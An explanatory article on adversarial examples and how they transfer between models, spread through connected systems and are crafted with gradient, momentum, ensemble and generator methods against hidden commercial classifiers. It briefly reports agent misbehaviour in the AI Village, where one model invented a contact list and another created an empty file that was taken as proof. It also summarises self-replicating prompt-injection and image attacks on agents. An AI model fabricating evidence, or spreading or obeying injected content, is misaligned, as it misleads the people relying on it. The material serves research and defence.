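# Adversarial examples that spread: automated generation, transfer between machine learning models, and propagation through connected systems

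## What is an adversarial example, and how can an attack on one model reach others?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong output, or an output the attacker has chosen. Usually, the attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts a person would not notice, and a model that had named the object correctly now names something else. Most of the research uses images, but the US standards institute NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, also lists adversarial examples made from speech, video, text, network traffic and software.

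An input that fools one model is a local problem unless it also fools models the attacker has never seen, other programs act on the fooled model's answer, or the systems that read the input pass it on. These three mechanisms have different requirements, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

### Models, budgets and attackers

A model is a function that takes numbers as input and returns a label or more numbers. An image classifier, for example, takes the brightness of every pixel and returns a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is its answer. The model's parameters, which are numbers set during training, determine how it turns input into output. Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer. The gradient of the loss shows how quickly the loss rises or falls with a small increase in each number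 it depends on. Developers use the gradient with respect to the parameters to adjust them and lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to find changes to the input that raise the loss.

Researchers limit how much the attacker may change an input, because otherwise the attacker could paste in a different picture and the model would be right to change its answer. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and for images it usually caps the change to each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, relate the budget to the precision of the data. A common digital image stores 8 bits per pixel and so discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not give different answers to two inputs that differ by less than that. In their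 best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step such an image can record, and this changed the label that a large image network gave to a photograph.

Researchers set a perturbation budget for convenience, but real attackers don't have to stay within it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls the small-perturbation setting a toy game. It is useful because the altered image keeps the original's label, so people don't have to relabel every attack image. He prefers a wider definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and he includes his own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a good vision system tagged only as "material". Under his definition, an adversarial example can fail to fool a model, which is why it makes sense to measure a model's error rate on adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer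 from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the narrower definition of a small, well-crafted change to a natural input.

Outside images and sound, it can be hard to say what counts as a "small" change. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a malware detector that examines the calls a program makes to the operating system. If an attacker replaces a call that writes to a file, there is no good way to say whether a call that reads from a file is a smaller change than one that writes to the system's settings registry. The altered program must also still run and do its harm, a constraint that doesn't apply to changing pixels in an image.

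An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradient directly. An attacker with black-box access cannot see these internals and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Goodfellow complains, fairly, that papers use "black box" inconsistently. In some, the attacker sees the model's probabilities; in others, the attacker sees only its final label or cannot query it at all. Two black-box success rates may therefore come from quite different attacks.

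Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Someone trying to get past a face recognition system at a door needs a targeted attack, because the system has to mistake them for a person who is allowed in.

An attacker who cannot see inside the model they want to fool, called the target model, can craft an adversarial example on another model to which they have full access. This second model is the source model, also called the surrogate or substitute model. The attacker then sends the example to the target model, and if it works there too, it has transferred. A "targeted" attack is one that aims for a chosen output, so an attack on a target model can be untargeted. The transfer rate is the share of examples crafted on the source model that also fool the target model. A rate of 40%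 means that 40 in 100 examples fool one given target, not that any single example fools 40% of the world's models.

### How tiny changes add up

It is not obvious why a change this small should matter to a model that copes well with ordinary noise. Goodfellow and colleagues answer with the simplest model there is, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

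In this example, the model answers "yes" when the score $s$ is above zero and "no" when it is below. Each input is a list of 1,000 numbers, and some of the model's weights are 0.02 while the rest are −0.02. One input scores 0.8, a clear "yes". The attacker may change each of its 1,000 numbers by at most ε = 0.05.

The attacker looks at the signs of the weights, lowers every input whose weight is positive by 0.05, and raises every input whose weight is negative by the same amount. Each change moves the score by only 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, but all of them move it the same way:

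$$0.05 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.02 = 1.0$$

The score drops from 0.8 to −0.2 and the answer flips. A budget of just over 0.04 would have done.

If the direction of each 0.001 change is instead chosen by tossing a coin, the changes mostly cancel. Their sum is zero on average, and its typical size is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The score ends up near 0.77 or 0.83, so the answer doesn't change. To flip the answer, the sum of the random changes would have to be about 25 times its typical size, which will not happen in practice.

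The attacker can move the score this far because the model has many inputs. At a fixed weight size, the shift from aligned changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the shift from random changes grows only with its square root. With ten inputs instead of 1,000, the attacker could move the score by only 0.01. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

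Real data bear this out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model of this kind to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of the images. After they shifted every pixel by 0.25 according to the sign of its weight, it erred on 99%. (On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 that sounds like a lot, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people still read them easily.)

Deep neural networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the example applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave linearly enough around any given input for the same sum to apply, with the gradient replacing the weights. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption on actual networks and found it false because the path from the original image to the adversarial one crosses many separate linear pieces. The example shows how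 thousands of negligible changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain what happens inside a deep network.

### The discovery that examples transfer

Attacks on simple models came first. NIST traces the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and to two 2004 papers that showed how to get messages past linear spam filters. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), brought the problem to the attention of deep learning researchers. A group led by Battista Biggio had independently published a gradient-based attack earlier that year, but the name "adversarial examples" comes from the Szegedy paper, and its co-author Goodfellow says he coined it.

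Most people had assumed that a network which recognises an image will also recognise anything extremely close to it. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by searching for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes the network assign a given wrong label $l$ to $x + r$, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it. The method worked on every image they tried and on all the networks they studied. One was AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, which they made label a series of unrelated pictures as an ostrich. Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits barely legible still left about half of them correctly classified, whereas crafted changes with roughly a sixteenth of that spread left none.

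To test whether adversarial examples fool only the network they were crafted on, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained small networks on each. They crafted examples on a network trained on the first half and fed them to a network of the same design trained on the second. The second network misclassified 2.1% of unaltered test images, 2.4% of images with random noise similar in size to the adversarial changes, and 5.9% of the adversarial examples.

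The effect is real but weak. The search had looked for the smallest change that would fool the source model, so even a slight difference in another model could be enough to make the example fail. Enlarging the same distortions from an average of about 0.06 to 0.1 on the brightness scale raised the error to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the larger size. Other pairs of networks trained on opposite halves of the data gave error rates between 22% and 50%. When two networks of different shapes were trained on the same half, examples made for either one fooled the other almost every time.

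So an attacker may need neither the target's parameters nor its training data. These results come from a handful of small networks and a set of handwritten digits, so they don't show how often such an attack works on a modern commercial system. Even in these tests, the rates above differ by a factor of two between seemingly similar pairs of networks.

### Reuse, cascade and self-replication

An adversarial example transfers when an input made to fool one model also fools another. Whether harm then spreads depends on how the models are connected and who sends the input.

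In reuse, the attacker finds one input that works and sends it repeatedly. Goodfellow points out that this breaks an assumption behind ordinary accuracy figures, that inputs arrive independently. A classifier that errs on one input in a hundred is 99% accurate as long as nobody is choosing inputs to fool it. But an attacker who finds one input it gets wrong can send only that input, and accuracy on that traffic is zero. If a thousand companies run identical copies of one filter, an input that fools one copy fools them all. If they run different filters, the input must also transfer between them. In both cases, someone has to deliver the input to each victim, so the damage grows with the number of deliveries.

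In a cascade, the altered input has to fool only the first model, so the attack does not depend on transfer. Other systems then take that model's wrong output as valid. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) describes a self-driving car in which a classifier identifies traffic signs and other software uses the label to decide whether to brake. If someone has altered a stop sign to fool the classifier, the braking software receives only a well-formed but false label, not the image. It would therefore fail to brake even if no adversarial image could fool it directly. A cascade happens only if a downstream system relies on the wrong output and no check in between catches the error.

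An error can cascade through connected agents without an attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents (language models that keep a memory, use tools and exchange messages) share a chat and a file store. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, while humans kept telling them that it did not exist. This is one anecdote from an experiment that gives its agents unusual freedom, so it is weak evidence of how common such episodes are. But the error spread among agents from more than one developer, as one would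 expect if cascades do not depend on transfer.

Self-replication is the route that most resembles a computer worm, because the systems that read the adversarial input also send it to others. The victim must be able to store what it reads and pass it on, which in practice means it must be an agent. A traffic-sign classifier cannot spread an adversarial image this way because it outputs only a label. The input must cause the agent to pass it along in a form that still works, and the next agent must be vulnerable to it. If the next agent runs on a different model, the attack must also transfer to that model. Once the input is spreading, blocking the original attacker does not help much, since every infected agent is now sending it too.

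Adversarial text can spread between agents through prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that a model reads and the model follows them against its user's intent. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes a demonstration called Morris II, in which planted text reproduced itself through email agents with no user involved. For images, the best-known case is *Agent Smith* (2024), which simulated up to one million agents chatting in random pairs. The researchers placed one adversarial image in one agent's memory, and the infection spread exponentially to almost all the agents without further intervention. All the agents ran on the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so the simulation demonstrates replication but does not test transfer between different models.

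## How does a program craft examples on a source model?

An attacker who cannot compute the target model's gradients has to start by getting hold of a source model.

### Getting a source model

The cheapest way to get a source model is to download one. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, are free, and most transfer research uses them as both source and target. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do the same in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, using models with different architectures trained on the same data. They note that researchers have rarely tested transfer between models trained on different data. Sharing training data makes transfer look easier than it would be for a real attacker, who may have no idea what data the target learned from. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) also argues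 that the usual test of transfer relies on an assumption that violates the black-box setting, and proposes tests that give the attacker no prior knowledge.

An attacker can also train a source model on data similar to the target's, as Szegedy and colleagues did when they split their dataset of handwritten digits in half. This requires a lot of labelled data, which the attacker may not have.

The remaining option is to let the target do the labelling. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a source model, which they call a substitute, on labels that the target itself returned. The attacker collects a few inputs of the right kind, for example ten images of each digit, and asks the target to label them. They then choose a network design that suits the task and train it on these labelled images. The first substitute is poor, because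 100 images are far too few, so the program makes new inputs out of the old ones:

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}(J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $S_\rho$ is the set of inputs in round $\rho$, $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the label the target gave to $x$, and $J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the gradient of the substitute's score for that label with respect to the input. The program shifts every pixel by a small step λ, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and keeps the old images. It then has the target label the new images and retrains the substitute on the whole set. This is meant to focus queries on directions in which the model's output is changing. Papernot and colleagues also tried using random noise to pick new inputs, but the substitutes failed to learn from them.

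The set doubles in each round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) reduced the number of queries by letting only 400 randomly chosen images produce new ones in each round after the third, so six rounds took 2,000 queries. They also reversed the step's direction every few rounds. With this change alone, a substitute agreed with a deep network on 89% of test digits, up from 78%.

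The first remote target was a model hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained deep networks on its customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits and 36 hours later had access to a classifier with 95% accuracy whose internals they could not see. Starting from 150 digits that the classifier had not trained on, they built a substitute with 81% accuracy, and the MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they crafted on it. They repeated the attack with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. This second substitute was only 67% accurate, but the MetaMind model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples crafted on it. An attacker can therefore succeed without the target's data or a particularly good copy of the target.

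Papernot and colleagues also conclude that the substitute's design has a limited effect, but their results only partly support this. At a perturbation budget of 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a substitute with exactly the target's architecture achieved a transfer rate of 76%, while other designs achieved 43% to 66%. The gap mostly closes at larger budgets, where the other designs level off between 72% and 80%.

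### Amazon, Google and tables of data

In 2016, Amazon and Google both offered services that trained classifiers on customers' data. Papernot and colleagues attacked one classifier on each service, using as the substitute logistic regression, a simple model that computes a separate weighted sum of the inputs for each label. After 800 queries, the Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of their adversarial examples and the Google model 88.94%. With 2,000 queries and both refinements, the Google figure rose to 97.72%.

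The researchers had trained both targets themselves on handwritten digits, and each was only about 92% accurate before the attack. The budget was 0.3, almost five times the 16/255 usual in research on photographs. Amazon's documentation revealed that its service used logistic regression, the same technique as the substitute. In the same paper, logistic regression models trained on separate sets of digits fooled one another more than 94% of the time, so the Amazon attack was close to the easiest case. Google had not disclosed its technique. The results proved that the method works against a hidden model, but they are too old to show how well it would work against either company's current systems.

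To test a defence on Google's service, Papernot and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data and had Google train a new classifier. That classifier misclassified 94.2% of the adversarial examples from a fresh substitute after three rounds of queries, and all of them after six.

Both services received the digits as a table, with a row for each image and a column for each pixel, but the procedure doesn't require the columns to be pixels. Some models for tables, however, have no gradient. A decision tree, for instance, applies a chain of yes-or-no tests to the columns, such as whether a value is above some threshold, and the result of the last test determines the label. To attack a tree, Papernot and colleagues find the end point that an input reaches, look for a nearby end point with a different label, and change only the columns that determine which of the two the input reaches.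 In their tests, the total change was about a tenth the size of the changes they used on other models.

An attacker who cannot see inside the target model has a harder time copying a decision tree than other kinds of model. Substitute deep neural networks matched at least 77% of the labels from every other kind of target, but only 49% to 63% of the labels from a decision tree. The tree still misclassified 87% of adversarial examples crafted on an ordinary logistic regression model.

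All of this evidence comes from digits, where every column of the data has the same scale and the attacker may change any column freely. In a table of loan applications, one column may hold an income and another a yes-or-no answer, and some columns describe facts that the applicant cannot change. A single ε for all columns would make no sense there, so the attacker has to write the rules for permitted changes by hand.

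### From a gradient to an adversarial image

The simplest crafting method is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

$J(x,y)$ is the source model's loss on image $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The program computes this gradient once, keeps only the sign of each component, and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, as in the earlier example with 1,000 inputs.

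In a deep network, unlike in that example, the slope of the loss may change considerably by the time every pixel has moved by the full budget. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, crafted examples on ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ε = 16/255. The fast gradient sign method fooled ResNet-50 itself on only 49% of the images.

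The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

The program starts from the original image and repeatedly moves every pixel by α. After each step, the operation $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255, which add up to ε. For a targeted attack, the program uses the target label in the loss and subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it, so that the loss for that label falls.

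Projected gradient descent is the same procedure started from a random point within the budget. Madry and colleagues introduced the random start. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) call it a significant improvement but find the method's name confusing, because other attacks also use gradients and projection and only the starting point is new. Many papers use the name for the procedure with or without the random start.

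With ten steps, the version without a random start fooled the source model, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of the images, more often than the single-step version did. But when Wang and colleagues tested the images on seven other networks, the single-step images succeeded more often, averaging 28.5% compared with 19.6% for the ten-step images.

### Countering overfitting

A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Here the program is in effect training an image, with the source model serving as the training data, so the image can overfit to that model. Methods that improve transfer are mostly adapted from methods that help models generalise.

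Yinpeng Dong and colleagues (2018) borrowed momentum. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the program keeps a running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The fraction scales each gradient to the same size, so that one steep step can't dominate. The decay factor μ sets how much past gradients count, and at μ = 1 they count in full. Suppose the gradient points toward brightening a pixel in four steps and toward darkening it in the fifth, with about equal strength each time. Plain iteration would darken the pixel in the fifth step, but the running total would still brighten it. The program thus ignores small local bumps in the source model's loss, which another model is unlikely to share. In the 2026 benchmark, momentum raised the average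 on the seven other networks from 19.6% to 34.3%.

Zhao and colleagues found that even momentum attacks transfer best within about ten steps, and that running them longer can make transfer worse.

Cihang Xie and colleagues (2019) randomly resize the image and pad its edges before each gradient computation. The program then computes the gradient of $J(T(x_t), y)$, where $T$ is a random transformation drawn again at each step. A change that depends on exact pixel positions in the source model stops working from one step to the next, so only changes that still work after resizing build up. Developers use the same technique, called data augmentation, when they train classifiers on shifted and rescaled photographs. Adding random resizing to momentum brought the average to 50.9%.

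Both methods still rely on a single source model, and any weakness peculiar to it can end up in the example. Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked several models at once. In one version of the idea, the program adds up the losses of $K$ source models:

$$J_{ens}(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, J(f_k(x), y)$$

The weights $w_k$ sum to 1, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Liu's group averaged the models' predicted probabilities, and Dong's group also tried averaging the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The reasoning is that a change that fools all the models at once is more likely to exploit something they have in common. Using momentum and four source models of the older convolutional type, Wang and colleagues fooled four vision transformers 54% of the time on average, compared with 23% when ResNet-50 was the only source model. Vision transformers have a quite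 different design from convolutional models, because they cut the image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

An example can also be too specific to one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for a single perturbation $v$ that changes a model's answer on most images, so that $f(x+v) \neq f(x)$ for most $x$. A program finds $v$ by optimising it over many images, which removes patterns that work only against a particular one. Attacking another image then takes one addition per pixel, but the program can no longer fit the change to that image.

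Generator networks avoid that compromise. The attacker trains a second network, $G$, that takes a clean image and outputs an altered one, and a final step cuts the alterations down to the budget:

$$x_{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}(G(x), \varepsilon)$$

During training, the source model stays fixed while the program adjusts $G$ to make that model err on many images. Afterwards, $G$ produces an adversarial version of any new image in a single forward pass, without computing a gradient. Training on many images prevents $G$ from overfitting any single image, but it can still overfit the source model. Later generators are therefore trained to disrupt the source model's intermediate layers, whose features tend to be less specific to one model than its final scores. Zhao and colleagues trained five generators and tested them on a vision transformer. An early generator, from 2018, fooled the transformer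 35% of the time and the best one 82%, compared with 21% for projected gradient descent.

### The 2017 competition

Researchers who publish an attack usually choose what to compare it with. To get a tougher test, Google Brain organised a contest at the 2017 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS) in which teams submitted attack and defence programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Kurakin and colleagues report 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences in the final round. Each attack had to alter 5,000 images that no team had seen, in batches of 100, with a budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255 drawn at random for each batch. It had 500 seconds per batch and could not query the defences.

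Dong's team from Tsinghua University won both attack tracks. Its untargeted entry combined momentum with an ensemble of eight public models, four of them trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust. It took ten steps per image and fooled the defences 78% of the time on average. The organisers' baseline, the fast gradient sign method, fooled them 35% of the time.

Targeted attacks did much worse. The same team won with 40%, compared with 20% for the best baseline. The team had seen no transfer of targeted examples in its own tests, so it crafted them directly on several commonly used models. This works against defenders who built on one of those models, as some evidently had. A company that builds its product on a public model takes the same risk.

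The winning attack and the winning defence both did much worse against some opponents than they did on average. The attack fooled the defence that best resisted it only 14% of the time, while the runner-up fooled every defence at least 34% of the time. The Tsinghua team also won the defence track, with a network that strips adversarial noise from an image before a classifier sees it. That defence labelled 95% of the adversarial images correctly on average, but only 12% of those from the attack it handled worst. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 54%, finished 24th overall.

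### Which improvements hold up

Since then, researchers have published more than a hundred methods for improving transfer, usually claiming to beat earlier ones. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested them on the same 1,000 images with the same budget, using ResNet-50 as the source model for most of them. Their headline averages include the source model and several defended models. The table gives their rates for ResNet-50 next to averages over the seven undefended networks that the attacks had not used. All the methods below the second row include momentum.

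| Untargeted method | Fools ResNet-50 (source) | Fools seven other networks (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 19.6% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% |
| Random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 50.9% |
| Mixing in other images (Admix) | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| Several resized copies per step (DEM) | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Random operators and perturbations (OPS) | 99.8% | 96.5% |

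Success on the source model, shown in the first column, is almost no help in predicting the second column. The last method and plain iteration look the same when judged only by their success on the source model.

Newer methods are not always better. AI-FGTM, which adapts its step size as it runs, averages 31.5% on the seven networks, less than the momentum method it was supposed to improve on. Wang and colleagues blame comparisons that leave out strong earlier methods. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, an earlier benchmark of more than 30 methods, also found unfair comparisons.

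Some methods average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at each step. Their inventors had compared them with Xie's random resizing using only one copy. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, a method that adds random noise scored 68.6% with 20 copies, while random resizing scored 65.4% with one copy and 76.5% with 20. With equal numbers of copies, random resizing beat all four later augmentation methods they tested, of which Admix did worst.

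The two benchmarks probably agree that resizing is the better transformation, even though Admix is ten points ahead of random resizing in the 2026 results above. Admix's lead likely comes more from using more copies per step, and so more computation, than from the transformation itself. DEM is essentially random resizing with several copies per step, and it beats Admix by 15 points.

Some of the 2026 conclusions are also stronger than the data support. Wang and colleagues write that ensembles that adjust each source model's weight outperform a plain average, and they cite four methods as support. Against the four transformers outside the ensemble, the plain average has a success rate of 54.4%. Three of the cited methods score between 54.1% and 55.3%, and the fourth scores 39.7%. Only one other method, which attacks many slightly different versions of the source models, is clearly better,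 at 71%.

Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, are harder. OPS fools the seven networks 96.5% of the time when any error counts, but only 24% of the time when the attack is targeted. The best targeted result in the benchmark is 78%, from L2T, which learns which transformations to combine at each step. That is far better than anything in the 2017 contest, though the conditions were easier because these networks had no defences, the budget was always 16/255, and the program took 300 steps per image.

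Perturbations with the same ε can also differ in how visible they are. Using five standard metrics of image similarity, Zhao and colleagues found that almost all the transfer methods distort the picture more noticeably than projected gradient descent does within the same budget. Wang and colleagues warn that many researchers test images stored with more precision than an ordinary image file can hold, whereas an attacker who has to upload a PNG or JPG loses the finest part of the perturbation.

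### What it costs

Computation depends mainly on how many gradients the program needs. The fast gradient sign method needs one per image, and a ten-step momentum attack needs ten. Using 20 altered copies of the image at each step raises the count to 200, and adding an ensemble of four models raises it to 800. The 2026 benchmark holds the number of steps constant but not the number of gradients per step, so its best methods may lead partly because they use more computation. Wang and colleagues themselves ask researchers to start reporting this overhead.

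The computing time is still small. In the 2017 contest, the baseline took 17 seconds for 100 images and the winner took 423 seconds, or about four seconds per image. The fourth-placed attack scored 77%, one point less than the winner, in 76 seconds. A generator or a universal perturbation requires nearly all its computation at the start, which suits an attacker who wants to alter thousands of images but is wasteful for one who needs a single image.

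An attacker who downloads a source model sends the target nothing before the attack, so the target's operator has no suspicious traffic to notice. Training a substitute takes a fixed number of queries to the target, between 800 and 6,400 in the experiments on Amazon and Google, and the attacker can then craft any number of examples without querying it again. Other black-box attacks use no source model and instead query the target to search for each example. Kurakin and colleagues note that this takes much longer per example but can suit an attacker who needs only a few, because there is no substitute to train.

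Human effort is harder to measure. For the MetaMind attack, people drew 100 digits and picked a network design, and the program did the rest. The Tsinghua team had to choose eight source models and set their weights. Much of that work can now be done by downloading code, because Wang and colleagues have released a single library that covers the methods in their benchmark. An attacker still has to decide which source model to use and how large a change people will overlook. An attacker who never queries the target makes both choices without knowing whether the example works on it.

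## Why does an example made for one model fool another?

Two linear models are enough to show when an adversarial example transfers. Like the model described earlier, each has 1,000 weights of 0.02 or −0.02. The attacker can see only one of them, the source model. As before, they shift each input by ε = 0.05 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight in the source model, which lowers that model's score by 0.001 per input and 1.0 in total.

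The target multiplies the same shifts by its own weights. Where its weight has the same sign as the source's, the shift lowers its score by 0.001, and where the signs differ, the shift raises it by 0.001. If the signs agree on 70% of the inputs, the target's score falls by

$$0.001 \times (700 - 300) = 0.4$$

At 95% agreement, the target's score falls by 0.001 × (950 − 50) = 0.9. If the target gave the original input a score of 0.8, the attack with 70% agreement leaves it at 0.4, which is still a "yes", while the attack with 95% agreement lowers it to −0.1 and flips the answer. If the signs agree on a share $p$ of the inputs, the target's score moves $2p - 1$ times as far as the source's. Two unrelated models agree on about half their signs, so the shifts roughly cancel.

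Flipping a score of 0.8 therefore takes more than 90% agreement, which is a lot to expect from two models trained separately. But an attacker with a larger budget needs less agreement. At 70%, an ε slightly above 0.1 is enough to flip the target. This is probably why the error in one of Szegedy and colleagues' tests rose from 5.9% to 43% when they enlarged the same distortions.

### Gradients that point the same way

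In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much an attack raises the target's loss if that loss is close to a straight line within the budget. When ε caps the overall length of the change, not the change to each pixel, the loss rises by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \cdot \lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert_2 \cdot \cos\theta$$

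Here $\nabla_x \ell$ is the gradient of the target's loss, and θ is the angle between it and the source's gradient. At θ = 0, the attack works as well as a white-box attack on the target. For the two linear models, cos θ is exactly $2p - 1$, so θ is 66 degrees at 70% agreement and 26 degrees at 95%.

The size of the target model's gradient does not depend on the source model. It tends to be smaller in a model whose developers regularised it, meaning that they penalised complexity during training. Such a model is harder to fool with examples made for any source model.

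To test the formula, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each source on a different 5,900. They tried several kinds of model, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The smaller the angle between the source's and target's gradients, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Within each kind of model, the more complex version was easier to attack.

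The complex versions were also worse sources, which the formula doesn't predict. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to bumps in a complex model's loss. The attack climbs a bump that would not exist if the model had trained on other data, and a simpler source has fewer such bumps. Even sources trained on a fifth of the data, about 1,200 images, produced attacks that transferred nearly as well.

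These results also held in a second experiment on Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to a program, and at most 30. One exception was the random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. Small changes fooled it easily on digits, but it was much harder to fool on malware. In the digit experiment, one tree split 8s from 9s by whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack on digits changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross some threshold in every tree, whereas the malware attack changed only a few features.

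All of this concerns small models and two-way decisions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* also found that the straight-line assumption is false for real deep networks, so the formula can help identify what matters but can't be used to calculate transfer rates. An attacker can't use it directly either, because measuring the angle requires the target's gradient.

### A shared region of adversarial examples

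If only one exact direction fooled the source, a slightly different target would usually escape. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many there are. They looked for directions at right angles to one another that each raise the source's loss enough to fool it. Under the same straight-line assumption, the largest possible number is

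$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \tfrac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor, d\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and α is the share of the gradient direction's effect that a direction needs in order to succeed. If a fifth of the effect is enough, there are 25 such directions. A model that is easy to fool along its gradient is thus easy to fool along many other directions too.

In tests on handwritten digits with two fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions fooled the source, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random perturbations from the space spanned by these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. The two networks therefore share a region of adversarial examples, often called an adversarial subspace. The shared region was much smaller for convolutional networks, the kind people use for images, where 15 directions fooled the source and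 about two of these also fooled the target.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image has to move before each model changes its answer, which is the distance to the model's decision boundary. In an adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was 1.64 units away on average, and the boundary of a second network, the target, was 0.32 units from the first. An attacker who moves the image about 20% further than necessary to fool the source will therefore typically fool the target as well. The gap grew to 0.63 units when the target had trained on adversarial examples, but the attacks moved images 5 units, well past both boundaries.

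Later researchers raised two objections to the idea that similar boundaries explain transfer. First, similarity is symmetrical, yet examples often transfer better from model A to model B than from B to A. Second, models with matching boundaries should make the same mistake, yet targeted examples transfer much less often than untargeted ones. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, answer that transfer depends on whether a boundary of the target model lies between a particular image and its altered version. This is true, but it nearly restates what transfer means.

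Katzir and Elovici made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digits and tried them all on 100 target networks that differed from the source only in their random starting parameters. For untargeted attacks, the success rates of examples made from the same digit had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all the examples. Whether an example transfers thus depends much more on the original image than on the particular perturbation. An attacker who has to disguise one given face can therefore do little to improve the odds by trying other perturbations. Katzir and Elovici argue that even an 80% chance is no use to someone trying to get past an airport camera. If the attacker is free to pick the image, though, they could first test many images on several models of their own.

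### When vulnerable models don't share weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues showed that two models can be accurate and vulnerable without being fooled by each other's adversarial examples. They started by training a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. At that stage, both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them.

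They then altered two pixels in the middle of every image. In the 3s, the two pixels had opposite signs, and in the 7s they had the same sign. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit, but only the quadratic model could use it. After training on the new images, flipping the sign of this product changed the quadratic model's answer but did not affect the linear model. The standard attack still fooled the linear model but not the quadratic one. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both.

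The images are artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way. But the experiment shows that vulnerability alone does not produce transfer, because the models also have to rely on the same things in the data.

### Predictive patterns that people don't see

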